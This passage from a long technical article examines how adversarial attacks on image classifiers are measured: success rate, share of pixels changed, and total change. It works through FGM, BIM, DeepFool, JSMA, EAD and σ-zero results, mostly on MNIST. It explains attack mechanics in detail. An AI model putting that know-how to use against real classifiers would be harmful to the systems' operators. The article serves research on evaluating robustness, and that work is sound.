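The toy classifier from the first section, f(x) = −2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − 1.6, shows the effect. For the image (0, 0.4, 0.5), f is −0.2, so the label is "7". To change it to "3", FGM raises f by darkening the first pixel and brightening the other two. With ε = 0.25 the unclipped result is (−0.25, 0.65, 0.75), which clipping turns into (0, 0.65, 0.75). Now f is 0.55 and the label is "3", but only two of the three pixels differ from the original, so the perturbation rate is 67%.

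The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for real digits. About 81% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are 0. If the gradient's sign would lower half of these background pixels, clipping keeps them at 0, so about 40% of the image is unchanged and the perturbation rate is about 60%. The estimate depends on that even split. If all the background pixels were pushed up, the rate would be near 100%, and if all were pushed down, it would be at most 19%. The 71.85% that Yu and colleagues measured for FGM would fit a split in which about 35% of the background pixels were pushed down.

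The estimate doesn't depend on ε. A black pixel that FGM pushes upward changes whether ε is 0.01 or 0.3, and one that it pushes downward stays at 0 in both cases. Increasing ε thirtyfold therefore leaves the perturbation rate the same, even though the success rate may rise from almost 0% to almost 100%. The rate does vary between images at a fixed ε, as Wei and colleagues note, because the gradient depends on the image and the network.

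BIM can also leave a pixel unchanged when its steps at that pixel cancel out. For all dense attacks, the perturbation rate also depends on whether the experimenter counts changed pixels before or after clipping. Before clipping, FGM's rate would be close to 100% on MNIST.

### Tiny changes, thresholds and rounding

A change of 0.001 counts as much as a change of 1 in the perturbation rate. An attack that brightens 700 pixels by 0.001 each has a perturbation rate of 89% and a total change of 0.7. An attack that turns 32 black pixels white has a rate of only 4.1%, although its total change is 32, about 46 times as large.

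An experimenter can set a threshold, such as 0.002, and ignore any smaller change. With this threshold, the first attack's rate drops from 89% to 0%. A threshold is useful even for changes that should be exactly zero, because computer arithmetic is inexact. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.30000000000000004, so the pixel would count as changed under a strict comparison. Yu and colleagues don't mention a threshold in their definition.

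Rounding has a similar effect. Most attacks compute with finer values than the 256 grey levels that an image file can store. Saving the altered image removes any change of less than half a level, or about 0.002, and rounds larger changes to whole levels.

The effect of rounding on the perturbation rate depends on the attack. JSMA sets pixels to full brightness, so rounding doesn't change them. FGM with ε = 0.25 moves most of the pixels it changes by about 64 levels, so rounding hardly affects the count. DeepFool and other attacks that minimise L2 distance can spread very small changes across the image, so rounding may sharply reduce their rate.

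Rounding can also undo an attack by moving the image back across the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner note that earlier work, except JSMA, had largely ignored this. They found that rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1 but does matter for their own, smaller perturbations. They therefore round every image to the 256 levels, adjust single pixels where necessary until the attack works again, and report all success rates on the rounded images. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a study of how to detect adversarial examples, likewise clips and rounds the attacked images before testing them. A perturbation rate measured after rounding describes an image that someone could save and send.

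### Sparse attacks since 2019

JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's attack are now mainly of historical interest. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues introduced a newer attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019). It starts from a real image of another class and moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels towards the image under attack, reducing the number of pixels that differ. They tested it on 1,000 images per network and reported the medians as decimals. These are evidently perturbation rates, because multiplying them by 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, gives whole numbers.

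On a network with defensive distillation, an untargeted attack had a median perturbation rate of 0.00765, or 6 pixels, compared with 65 pixels for JSMA. On a network trained to withstand L∞ attacks, the same untargeted attack had a median of 0.071, or 56 pixels, about nine times as many as on the distilled network. Perturbation rate depends on both the attack and the classifier, so comparing rates from different networks can't separate their effects.

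Cinà and colleagues attack the count itself. Minimising L0 distance is difficult because the number of changed pixels jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a pixel moves and then stays flat, which leaves no useful gradient. Trying every combination isn't practical either: there are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 9 pixels out of 784. Their attack, σ-zero, replaces the count with a smooth version in which each pixel contributes

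δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 1 adds 0.999 to the smooth count, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91, and a change of 0.001 adds 0.001. The tiny changes that inflate the ordinary count therefore add little to the smooth one. The smooth count also has a gradient, so the attack can lower it step by step while searching for a wrong label.

The smooth count alone led the attack to change every pixel slightly, so Cinà and colleagues added a threshold that starts at 0.3. After each step, the attack resets all changes below the threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the image is adversarial, which resets more pixels, and falls while it isn't. After 1,000 steps, the attack returns the adversarial example it found with the fewest changed pixels.

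They tested σ-zero and several other attacks, all untargeted, on the full MNIST test set. Both networks had been trained on adversarial examples, which makes them harder to fool. The table gives the median number of changed pixels, with the rate in brackets. FMN is a fast attack that works with several distances, EAD is built for L1 distance, and SparseFool is a sparse version of DeepFool.

| Attack | First network | Second network |
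|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 16 (2.0%) | 9 (1.1%) |
| Brendel and colleagues' attack | 18 (2.3%) | 18 (2.3%) |
| FMN | 29 (3.7%) | 24 (3.1%) |
| EAD | 49 (6.3%) | 48 (6.1%) |
| SparseFool | 469 (59.8%) | 463 (59.1%) |

σ-zero fooled both networks on every image. Its lead over Brendel and colleagues' attack is small on the first network and twofold on the second. SparseFool changed well over half of the pixels, about as many as the estimate for FGM, so an attack designed to be sparse doesn't always produce a sparse perturbation.

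Even σ-zero doesn't always find the smallest set of pixels. Cinà and colleagues also measured how often attacks succeed when they can change at most 24 pixels, or 3.1% of the image. On the second network, σ-zero succeeded on 98.11% of the images, while Sparse-RS, a random search that doesn't use gradients, succeeded on 98.92%. σ-zero therefore missed a successful perturbation of 24 pixels or fewer on at least 81 of the 10,000 test images.

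## How is perturbation degree calculated, and against what total?

Yu and colleagues define perturbation degree as the "ratio of the total manipulated pixel value to the overall image pixel value summation". They don't say which sum they mean, and on MNIST the two plausible totals give results that differ by a factor of about 7.5.

### Two possible totals

The reference total could be the summed pixel values of the original image:

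degree by image total = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ₇₈₄|) / (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇₈₄)

It could also be the largest sum that an image of this size can have. No pixel can exceed 1, so on MNIST that sum is 784:

degree by pixel count = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ₇₈₄|) / 784

Both formulas have the L1 distance as the numerator. Degree by pixel count divides it by the number of pixels, which gives the average absolute change across all pixels, including unchanged ones. Degree by image total divides it by the total of the original image's pixel values. An attack that completely erases a digit always has a degree by image total of 100%, while its degree by pixel count is about 13% for an average digit.

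The perturbation degree relative to the sum of an image's pixel values equals the degree relative to its pixel count, divided by its mean pixel value. The mean on MNIST is about 0.13, so the degree relative to the sum is about 7.5 times as large.

Degree by pixel count can't exceed the perturbation rate, because no pixel can change by more than 1, but degree by image total can go far beyond 100%. If an attack turns an average digit into a plain white square, it adds 680 to pixel values that summed to 104, so the degree is 654% by image total and 87% by pixel count.

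The definition doesn't mention absolute values. Without them, an attack that turned 30 white pixels black and 30 black pixels white would have a perturbation degree of zero instead of 7.7% by pixel count. Yu and colleagues probably summed absolute changes, since they do so explicitly in another formula in the paper.

Perturbation degree is less sensitive to tiny changes than perturbation rate. The attack from the previous section that brightens 700 pixels by 0.001 each has a rate of 89% but a degree by pixel count of 0.09%. Rounding to whole grey levels changes the degree by pixel count by at most 0.2 percentage points. The pixel scale doesn't affect the degree as long as the numerator and denominator use the same scale. On the 0-to-255 scale, the largest possible total is 784 × 255 = 199,920.

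### Two attacks on one image

For example, an MNIST image might have pixel values that sum to 100. Attack A turns 32 black pixels white, and attack B changes 500 pixels by 0.05 each.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation rate | 4.1% | 63.8% |
| L1 distance | 32 | 25 |
| Degree by image total | 32% | 25% |
| Degree by pixel count | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| L2 distance | 5.66 | 1.12 |
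| L∞ distance | 1 | 0.05 |
| Mean change per altered pixel | 1 | 0.05 |

The two attacks have similar perturbation degrees, but attack B alters 16 times as many pixels, while attack A has five times the L2 distance and 20 times the L∞ distance. Perturbation degree doesn't reflect these differences because it uses the L1 distance, which is the same for twenty changes of 0.05 as for one change of 1.

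The last row of the table recovers some of the lost information. It divides the L1 distance by the number of altered pixels, and a reader can calculate it from published percentages:

mean change per altered pixel = degree by pixel count / perturbation rate

For attack B this is 3.19% / 63.8% = 0.05. The formula works because both percentages have 784 as their denominator, so it doesn't work when degree is calculated against the image total.

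On a single image, the choice of total can't change which attack has the higher degree. Attack A's degree is 1.28 times attack B's by either formula. The choice can change which attack has the higher average over several images, because dividing by the image total gives more weight to digits with little ink. Suppose one image has a pixel sum of 50 and another has a sum of 150. Attack C has an L1 distance of 20 on both. Attack D has an L1 distance of 10 on the faint image and 36 on the bold one. Attack C has the lower average degree by pixel count (2.6% against 2.9%), but attack D has the lower average by image total (22% against 26.7%).

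### Measured totals on MNIST

Few papers on attacks report L1 distances, but Chen, Sharma and colleagues measured them for several attacks on the same MNIST network in *EAD* (2017). They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images, each with a randomly chosen wrong digit as the target. For FGM and BIM, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. The table gives the average L1 distance over successful attempts. The degrees by image total are approximate because they were calculated by dividing that average by 104, the pixel sum of an average digit.

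| Attack | Success rate | L1 distance | Degree by pixel count | Degree by image total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 42.5% | 127.2 | 16.2% | 122% |
| BIM | 100% | 71.4 | 9.1% | 69% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 100% | 22.5 | 2.9% | 22% |
| EAD, combined rule | 100% | 17.4 | 2.2% | 17% |
| EAD, L1 rule | 100% | 14.1 | 1.8% | 14% |

EAD has the lowest totals because it is the only one of these attacks that tries to reduce the L1 distance. It minimises a sum of three terms:

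c · f(x′) + β · (L1 distance) + (L2 distance)²

The function f falls as the target digit's score rises relative to the others, and c and β set the weight of the first two terms. After each gradient step, EAD returns every pixel that has moved by β or less to its original value and moves the rest back toward theirs by β. This removes small changes that contribute little to the wrong label. Of all the successful images it finds, EAD keeps the one with the smallest L1 distance (the L1 rule) or the smallest combined L1 and L2 penalty (the combined rule).

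A lower total change comes with larger changes to single pixels. When Chen and colleagues raised β from 0 to 0.01 under the combined rule, the average L1 distance fell from 22.6 to 13.6, which lowers the degree by pixel count from 2.9% to 1.7%. But the L2 distance rose from 1.95 to 2.40, and the largest change to any pixel rose from 0.51 to 0.85.

The toy classifier from the first section, f(x) = −2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − 1.6, shows why. For the image (0, 0.5, 1), f is 0.9, and the attacker has to bring it down to 0. The sign method moves all three pixels by 0.18, for a total of 0.54. DeepFool's changes of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 add up to 0.5. The attacker gets the smallest possible total, 0.45, by moving only the first pixel, because no other pixel has more effect per unit of change. That change is more than twice as large as any change the other two attacks make.

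### Which total did Yu and colleagues use?

Yu and colleagues' FGM results on MNIST provide a test of the two formulas. They report a perturbation rate of 71.85%, or about 563 pixels, and a perturbation degree of 20.63%. FGM moves pixels by ε, so the mean change per altered pixel should equal ε, or slightly less if clipping shortens some steps.

- If 20.63% is a degree by pixel count, the mean change is 0.2063 / 0.7185 = 0.287.
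- If it is a degree by image total, the L1 distance is 20.63% of about 104, or 21.5. Divided among 563 pixels, this gives a mean change of about 0.04.

A step of 0.04 is probably too small for the 92.4% success rate that Yu and colleagues report. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for the smallest step with which the fast gradient sign method fooled a network on 90% of the images. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the step was 0.26 of the image's brightest pixel, which is close to 1 in most digits. A fully connected network was easier to fool but still needed 0.11, nearly three times 0.04. A step just under 0.3 fits the LeNet result well. It also matches the setting of 0.3 that Yu and colleagues give for their CIFAR-10 experiments. They used the CleverHans library, and a later release of it has 0.3 as the default for an iterative attack.

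The L1 distances that Chen and colleagues measured support the same conclusion. Their FGM attacks had an average ε of 0.296 and an average total change of 127.2, which is larger than the pixel sum of an average digit. An FGM attack with a step of this size therefore can't plausibly have a degree by image total near 20%. The degree by pixel count was 16.2%, somewhat below 20.63%, apparently because the attacks altered fewer pixels, about 430 (127.2 divided by 0.296) compared with 563 for Yu and colleagues.

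Yu and colleagues give DeepFool's perturbation degree on MNIST as 3.41%. That is an L1 distance of 26.7 if the total is the number of pixels, or about 3.5 if it is the sum of the image's pixel values. Under the combined rule, the lowest average L1 distance that Chen and colleagues report for EAD is 7.3, even for the easiest target digit. EAD is designed to keep L1 distance low, whereas DeepFool minimises L2 distance and alters most of the image, so DeepFool is unlikely to need only half as much total change. The pixel-count figure of 26.7 is more plausible, as it is close to the 22.5 of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. This comparison is only rough, because the networks differ and DeepFool's attacks were untargeted.

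Elsewhere in their paper, Yu and colleagues give DeepFool a "perturbation degree" of 0.05 on MNIST, rather than 3.41%. If the 3.41% is the total change divided by the number of pixels in the image, then dividing it by the share of pixels altered (65.92%) gives a mean change of 0.052 per altered pixel, which matches the 0.05. They may therefore have used one name for two quantities. If the 3.41% is instead a share of the sum of the image's pixel values, the mean change would be only 0.007.

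The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. FGM with a step of 0.3 had a perturbation degree of 21%, almost the same as on MNIST. Equal steps should give similar degrees on the two datasets when calculated by pixel count. When calculated by image total, the degree should be several times lower on CIFAR-10 because its images are much brighter, with a mean pixel value of about 0.47. Neither formula fits the 21% exactly. FGM should change nearly every colour value by up to 0.3, but 21% means an average change of 0.21 by pixel count and 0.10 by image total.

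DeepFool's 3% on CIFAR-10 fits neither formula well, and it fits the pixel-count formula worse. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so 3% is an L1 distance of about 92 by pixel count or 43 by image total. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed an L1 distance of only 13.6, even though it had to reach a random target class. The network that Yu and colleagues attacked may have been harder to fool, but they don't give enough detail to check.

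The published MNIST figures are probably degrees by pixel count, because degree by image total would require FGM to succeed with an implausibly small step. The wording of the definition also favours degree by image total, since "overall image pixel value summation" most naturally means the sum of the image's own pixels, but the MNIST numbers are stronger evidence. This is an inference from published numbers, because Yu and colleagues give no formula in symbols and no link to code that would settle the question.

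### DeepFool's relative measure

Yu and colleagues credit their measures to the DeepFool paper and to Carlini and Wagner. Neither of those papers uses perturbation degree. The closest measure is the one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use, which does divide by the image but with L2 lengths instead of sums:

relative L2 = average over the test images of ‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

Besides the fast gradient sign method, they compared DeepFool with an older optimisation method by Szegedy and colleagues, which they didn't run on ImageNet.

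| Network and dataset | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign method | Older optimisation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | not tested |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | not tested |

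DeepFool's perturbations are the smallest in every row, though its lead over the older method is slight on two of the networks.

These ratios can't be converted into perturbation degrees, because two perturbations with the same L1 distance can have very different L2 distances. In the example above, attack A's L1 distance is only 28% higher than attack B's, but its L2 distance is five times as high.

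A relative measure also depends on how the experimenter represents the image. A step of 0.26 on all 784 pixels has an L2 length of 0.26 × √784 = 7.3. An average MNIST digit has a length of about 9.4, so the fast gradient sign method should have a relative L2 of about 0.8 on LeNet, not 1.0. One possible explanation is that the experiment first subtracted the average training image from each digit, a common preprocessing step. This shortens x but leaves δ unchanged, which raises the ratio.

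Inverting the colours has a larger effect. The same digits drawn in black on white have a mean pixel value of about 0.87, and their pixels sum to about 680 instead of 104. For a perturbation with an L1 distance of 25, inversion lowers the degree by image total from 24% to 3.7%, although the attack changes each pixel by as much as before. The degree by pixel count is 3.2% in both cases.

### What dividing by the image does to comparisons between datasets

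Datasets differ in brightness and image size, so the choice of denominator can exaggerate or shrink the difference in perturbation degree between them. Chen and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the distances they measured and ratios based on average images. An average CIFAR-10 image has a pixel sum of about 1,450 and an L2 length of about 30.

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST divided by CIFAR-10 |
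|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 22.5 | 13.6 | 1.6 |
| Degree by pixel count | 2.9% | 0.44% | 6.5 |
| Degree by image total | 22% | 0.94% | 23 |
| L2 distance | 1.97 | 0.39 | 5.0 |
| Relative L2 | 0.21 | 0.013 | 16 |

The attack had to change MNIST digits more than CIFAR-10 images by every measure, but the ratio ranges from 1.6 to 23. Dividing by the number of values accounts for the larger size of CIFAR-10 images. Dividing by the image total also accounts for their brightness, which increases the ratio by a further factor of about 3.5. That increase comes from MNIST's black background, not from how easily either network is fooled.

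The same effect partly explains why DeepFool's relative L2 falls from 0.20 on the MNIST LeNet to 0.030 on the CIFAR-10 LeNet, though the L2 distances in the table above already differ fivefold before any division. A paper that compares datasets can avoid most of the confusion by reporting the L1 distance, the number of values per image and the mean pixel value, so that readers can calculate either degree.

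Later work has mostly used other measures. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) lists the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ distances and the proportion of altered pixels among the common measures of distortion, but not perturbation degree. *POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) cites the paper by Yu and colleagues but reports L2 distance per pixel for its own attack.

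## Why are the three measures reported together, and why on MNIST?

An attack can do well on any one of the three measures by doing badly on another. It can reach a success rate of 100% if there is no limit on its changes, and its perturbation rate and degree are both 0% if it changes nothing. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how widely the attack spread its changes (perturbation rate) and how much it changed the images in total (perturbation degree).

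### Success without its price

Two DeepFool experiments on MNIST show how much a success rate can hide. Yu and colleagues report a success rate of 98.9%. Podder and Ghosh (2024), in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, report an accuracy under attack of about 1%, which is a success rate of 99%. But Podder and Ghosh's images had changed far more. They measured the change by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 is

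PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared change)

A lower peak signal-to-noise ratio means a larger change. The reported 2.6 decibels for DeepFool corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.74 per pixel. Erasing an average digit would give about 9.5 decibels, or 0.33 per pixel, so the DeepFool images differed more from the originals than blank images would. DeepFool normally finds small perturbations, so there was probably an error, perhaps a failure to clip the pixels, that can't be detected from the success rate.

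A contest can make success rates comparable by limiting the perturbation in advance. The MNIST Challenge ranks attacks by their success rate against a network trained to resist them, and limits how much an attack can change any pixel. *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (2018) compares the attacks on the contest's leaderboard with one that generates new images of digits and ignores the limit. The generated images had the highest success rate, but the paper acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat unfair.

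Allowing a larger perturbation usually makes an attack more successful. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) used three methods to perturb MNIST images, with perturbations of L2 length 0 to 4, and the accuracy of a LeNet network fell as the length increased. Wei and colleagues ran untargeted FGM with ε = 0.2 and fooled their network on about 90% of the images, ranging from 77% for the digit 2 to 99.5% for the digit 1. With ε = 0.05, the success rate was below 35% for every digit. They concluded that success rate alone isn't enough to describe an attack.

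Targeted attacks don't always follow this pattern. For one image of a 1, Wei and colleagues reached target 8 at ε = 0.1, target 7 at 0.15, and targets 2 and 3 at 0.3, but none of the other five digits at any setting up to 0.4. A single large step can move an image past the region where the network outputs the target digit.

### The 2018 comparison

Yu and colleagues compared FGM, BIM and DeepFool on MNIST using all three measures. The network they attacked had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and its clean accuracy was 99.2% after ten passes through the training data. The attacks came from version 2.0.0 of the CleverHans library. The last column of the table is the perturbation degree divided by the perturbation rate, and it doesn't appear in their paper.

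| Attack | Success rate | Perturbation rate | Perturbation degree | Mean change per altered pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 92.4% | 71.85% | 20.63% | 0.287 |
| BIM | 99.0% | 63.78% | 13.64% | 0.214 |
| DeepFool | 98.9% | 65.92% | 3.41% | 0.052 |

The mean changes are about 73, 55 and 13 levels on the 256-level grey scale, if the published degrees are relative to the pixel count, which is the more likely reading. On the other reading, the changes would be smaller, but the ratios between the attacks would be roughly the same.

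BIM did better than FGM on every measure. Its attack success rate was 6.6 percentage points higher, it altered about 500 pixels per image instead of 563, and it made a third less total change. DeepFool also did better on every measure, and made a sixth as much total change as FGM.

BIM and DeepFool are much harder to tell apart by success rate or perturbation rate. Their success rates differ by a negligible 0.1 points, and their perturbation rates by about 17 pixels per image. Reporting only these two measures would make the attacks look nearly the same, even though their perturbation degrees differ by a factor of four.

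FGM perturbed the images most but had a low success rate. Yu and colleagues expected the attack with the most perturbation to succeed most often, so they took this as a sign that the three measures can't fully explain how well an attack works. But their expectation only holds for one attack run with different perturbation budgets. Between attacks, the direction of the perturbation matters too. FGM chooses its direction once, at the original image, while BIM and DeepFool correct theirs at each step.

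Zhang and Li state the opposite rule, that success rate is inversely proportional to perturbation size. This can be true when an attack with a better search replaces a cruder one, as BIM's advantage over FGM shows, but it is false for FGM alone, whose success rate rose with ε in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

Yu and colleagues don't state the budgets they used for FGM and BIM in this table, which weakens the comparison. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, but FGM and BIM can use up their budget even when a smaller change would have worked. A smaller budget might therefore have lowered BIM's total change, and part of the fourfold gap between BIM and DeepFool may come from the choice of budget.

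### Why the price needs two figures

BIM and DeepFool differ mainly in perturbation degree, while DeepFool and JSMA, the sparse attack that sets pixels to full brightness, differ mainly in perturbation rate. Papernot and colleagues report that successful JSMA attacks altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, so their perturbation degree by pixel count was at most 4.02%, close to DeepFool's 3.41%. But DeepFool altered about 517 pixels by 0.05 each, and JSMA altered about 32 pixels by up to 1 each. The comparison is rough because the networks differed and JSMA's attacks were targeted, but those differences alone can't explain a sixteenfold difference in perturbation rate.

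A count of altered pixels has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure how much each pixel changed. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) compares attacks by success rate, the network's confidence in the wrong label, and the number of altered pixels. Its own attack alters one pixel, the fewest a successful attack can change. On MNIST, this would be a perturbation rate of 0.13%.

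The number of altered pixels can matter even when the changes are too faint to see. In *COPYCAT*, Khormali, Abusnaina and colleagues (2019) attacked networks that detect malicious software from greyscale images of program files. The pixels represent the program's code, so altering them can break the program. The five standard attacks they tried altered between 71% and 93% of the pixels, and none of the resulting programs ran.

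### When one attack dominates another

One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. In the 2018 comparison, BIM and DeepFool both dominate FGM. Neither BIM nor DeepFool dominates the other, because BIM has a slightly higher success rate and a slightly lower perturbation rate, while DeepFool has the lower perturbation degree. A reader who treats those two slight differences as ties can prefer DeepFool.

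The results of Khormali and colleagues, who used L2 distance instead of perturbation degree, show a clearer trade-off. The table shows three of their attacks on two collections of programs, one for Windows and one for internet-connected devices (IoT). C&W is Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Programs | Attack | Success rate | Altered pixels | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | FGM | 99.08% | 83.92% | 25.86 |
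| Windows | C&W | 99.45% | 71.44% | 4.09 |
| Windows | DeepFool | 99.45% | 75.68% | 3.23 |
| IoT | FGM | 93.19% | 93.33% | 26.98 |
| IoT | C&W | 100% | 87.22% | 2.44 |
| IoT | DeepFool | 100% | 90.41% | 3.68 |

On the Windows programs, C&W altered fewer pixels than DeepFool but had a larger L2 distance, so neither dominated. On the IoT programs, C&W did better on both measures and so dominated DeepFool. Both attacks dominated FGM on both datasets. One attack can therefore dominate another on one dataset but not on a different one.

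Each additional measure makes it less likely that one of two attacks will beat the other on every measure. If the attacks' rankings on the measures were independent and there were no ties, the chance of this would be 50% with two measures and 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, with three. In practice the measures are related, so the chance is probably higher, but often neither attack is better on all three, and the choice between them depends on what the attacker or experimenter cares about.

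An attack that does better on all three measures can take much longer to run. BIM and DeepFool were better than FGM on all three in the main comparison. In a separate test by Yu and colleagues, attacking 1,000 MNIST images took 0.94 seconds with FGM, 7.65 seconds with BIM and 44.3 seconds with DeepFool, so BIM took about 8 times as long as FGM and DeepFool about 47 times as long.

Running times are harder to compare than the other figures because they depend on the software and hardware. On an MNIST LeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 110 milliseconds per image for DeepFool and 20 for the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact times because they had written only some of their attacks to process hundreds of images at once.

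### Dividing success by perturbation

A simple way to avoid trade-offs is to combine the figures into one score. The documentation page AdvSecureNet's *Evaluation*, for a Python toolkit of attacks and defences, defines such a score under the name "perturbation effectiveness":

perturbation effectiveness = attack success rate / size of the perturbation

The perturbation's size can be an L1, L2 or L∞ distance. According to the page, the score is meant to separate attacks that succeed often with large perturbations from attacks that succeed less often with small ones. But a high score could come from a high success rate or a small perturbation, so a reader can't tell from the score which kind of attack produced it.

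The 2018 figures give these scores, with perturbation degree or perturbation rate as the size:

| Attack | Success rate / degree | Success rate / perturbation rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGM | 4.5 | 1.29 |
| BIM | 7.3 | 1.55 |
| DeepFool | 29.0 | 1.50 |

DeepFool wins easily by degree, and BIM wins narrowly by perturbation rate. The choice of denominator therefore decides which attack comes first.

A bigger problem is that an attack can score well even if it usually fails. Suppose an attack fools the network on only 5% of the images, with a perturbation degree of 0.1%. Its score is 5 / 0.1 = 50, well above DeepFool's 29. The same can happen when an experimenter changes the budget of a single attack. In the licence-plate experiment described earlier, dividing the success rate by the spot's brightness gives 0.46 for the faint spot (23 / 50) and 0.36 for the bright one (93 / 255), so the faint spot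 scores higher even though it fails on 77% of the images.

The all-images formula for success rate can make this worse, because it counts the network's own errors, 0.8% of the images here, as successes for the attack. An attack with a perturbation degree of 0.01% would score 80 even if it fooled the network on no additional images. AdvSecureNet avoids this particular error by counting only images that the network originally classified correctly.

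An experimenter can compare attacks more fairly by holding one quantity fixed, comparing either success rates at the same perturbation size or perturbation sizes at the same success rate. The HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics* documentation recommends measuring an attack's effect as a function of its effort, such as the perturbation size or the number of queries to the model, which gives a curve instead of a single score.

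If a single number is needed, the area under such a curve is safer than one ratio because it covers many settings, so an attack can't get a good result from one setting where it barely changes the images and almost always fails. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) describes a measure that integrates the curve of average distortion against success rate.

### How standard are the three names?

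Yu and colleagues present the three measures as current practice and cite the DeepFool paper and Carlini and Wagner's paper for them. Neither paper uses this set:

- Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report relative L2, along with a similar ratio for L∞ distance and the computing time. They don't count altered pixels.
- Carlini and Wagner report a success rate and one average distance for each attack. The distance is the one that the attack tries to minimise, so only the L0 attacks have a count of altered pixels.

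Papernot and colleagues come closer, because they report success rate together with the share of altered pixels. Yu and colleagues also cite the Papernot paper, but for its method of finding sensitive pixels.

Searches found no other papers that use all three names as a set. A search can miss papers, but a standard set would be easy to find. Of the three names, only "attack success rate" is common. "Perturbation rate" has no fixed meaning in research on images. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) compares attacks at "perturbation rates" of 8, 9 and 10, which are probably limits, in grey levels, on how much each pixel can change, not the share of pixels changed.

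Papers report success together with the size of the perturbation much more often than they use the names of these three measures. According to *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (2023), papers usually describe an adversarial image by the attack's settings, its success rate, and the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ distances. A paper on MNIST that reports both L0 and L1 therefore reports the perturbation rate and the degree by pixel count under other names. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* lists success rate as a measure of effectiveness, and distances and the number of altered pixels as measures of stealth.

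Research on radio signals uses a similar pair of measures. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) treats success rate and perturbation-to-signal ratio as the two critical measures of an attack. The ratio is the power of the perturbation divided by the power of the original signal, in decibels. Because power depends on squared values, this is the square of DeepFool's relative L2, expressed in decibels. DeepFool's average relative L2 of 0.20 on the MNIST LeNet corresponds to about −14 decibels.

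Other papers fix the perturbation budget and report only the classifier's performance. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports clean accuracy, success rate on correctly classified images, and accuracy under attack, with a limit on the perturbation. These measures are enough if the perturbation only has to stay within the limit, but they don't show how much of the budget an attack used or how many pixels it altered.

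### Why MNIST?

Yu and colleagues chose MNIST as one of the two most popular image classification datasets, along with CIFAR-10. It is popular for practical reasons, several of which also make the three measures easier to calculate and interpret.

MNIST images are greyscale, so there is no need to choose between counting pixels and counting colour values. Their pixel values also have a fixed range, which sets a maximum for perturbation degree.

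Even small networks classify clean MNIST images accurately, so nearly every error under attack comes from the attack, and the choice of formula for success rate hardly matters. The networks in the DeepFool paper mislabelled 1% and 1.7% of the original MNIST images, compared with 11.5% and 22.6% on CIFAR-10.

MNIST images are small, so experiments on them run quickly. At the speeds that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report, DeepFool would need about 18 minutes to attack 10,000 MNIST images on a LeNet, and about three hours for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on their more accurate network. The older optimisation method would need more than 11 hours on MNIST and almost six days on CIFAR-10. Speed matters for comparisons because an experimenter has to repeat each attack for many images, budgets and sometimes target classes.

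Some attacks are feasible only on small images. JSMA's search through pairs of pixels is manageable on an MNIST digit, but Carlini and Wagner estimate that each step on an ImageNet photograph would require about 2³⁶ (69 billion) comparisons. They couldn't run the attack on ImageNet, so they recorded it as failing on every image.

Researchers also use MNIST as a first test before trying more demanding systems. *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations* (2018) tampers with a network's weights instead of its input images. Its main target is a face-verification system, but because such networks are demanding to train and test, the paper first tries the method on a "toy" MNIST model. PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, also uses an MNIST classifier in its tutorial on the fast gradient sign method. Researchers can therefore compare new attacks with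 many earlier results, although differences in networks and settings often make direct comparison difficult.

MNIST is easy to classify, but attacks have to change its images a lot. Chen and colleagues call it the most difficult to attack of their three datasets, ahead of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack used the easiest target for each MNIST image, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.13, or about 33 grey levels. Their untargeted version needed only 0.004 on ImageNet, about one grey level. MNIST is therefore convenient for measuring attacks but not typical of the images that attackers might target elsewhere.

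## Can the three measures tell which attack is better?

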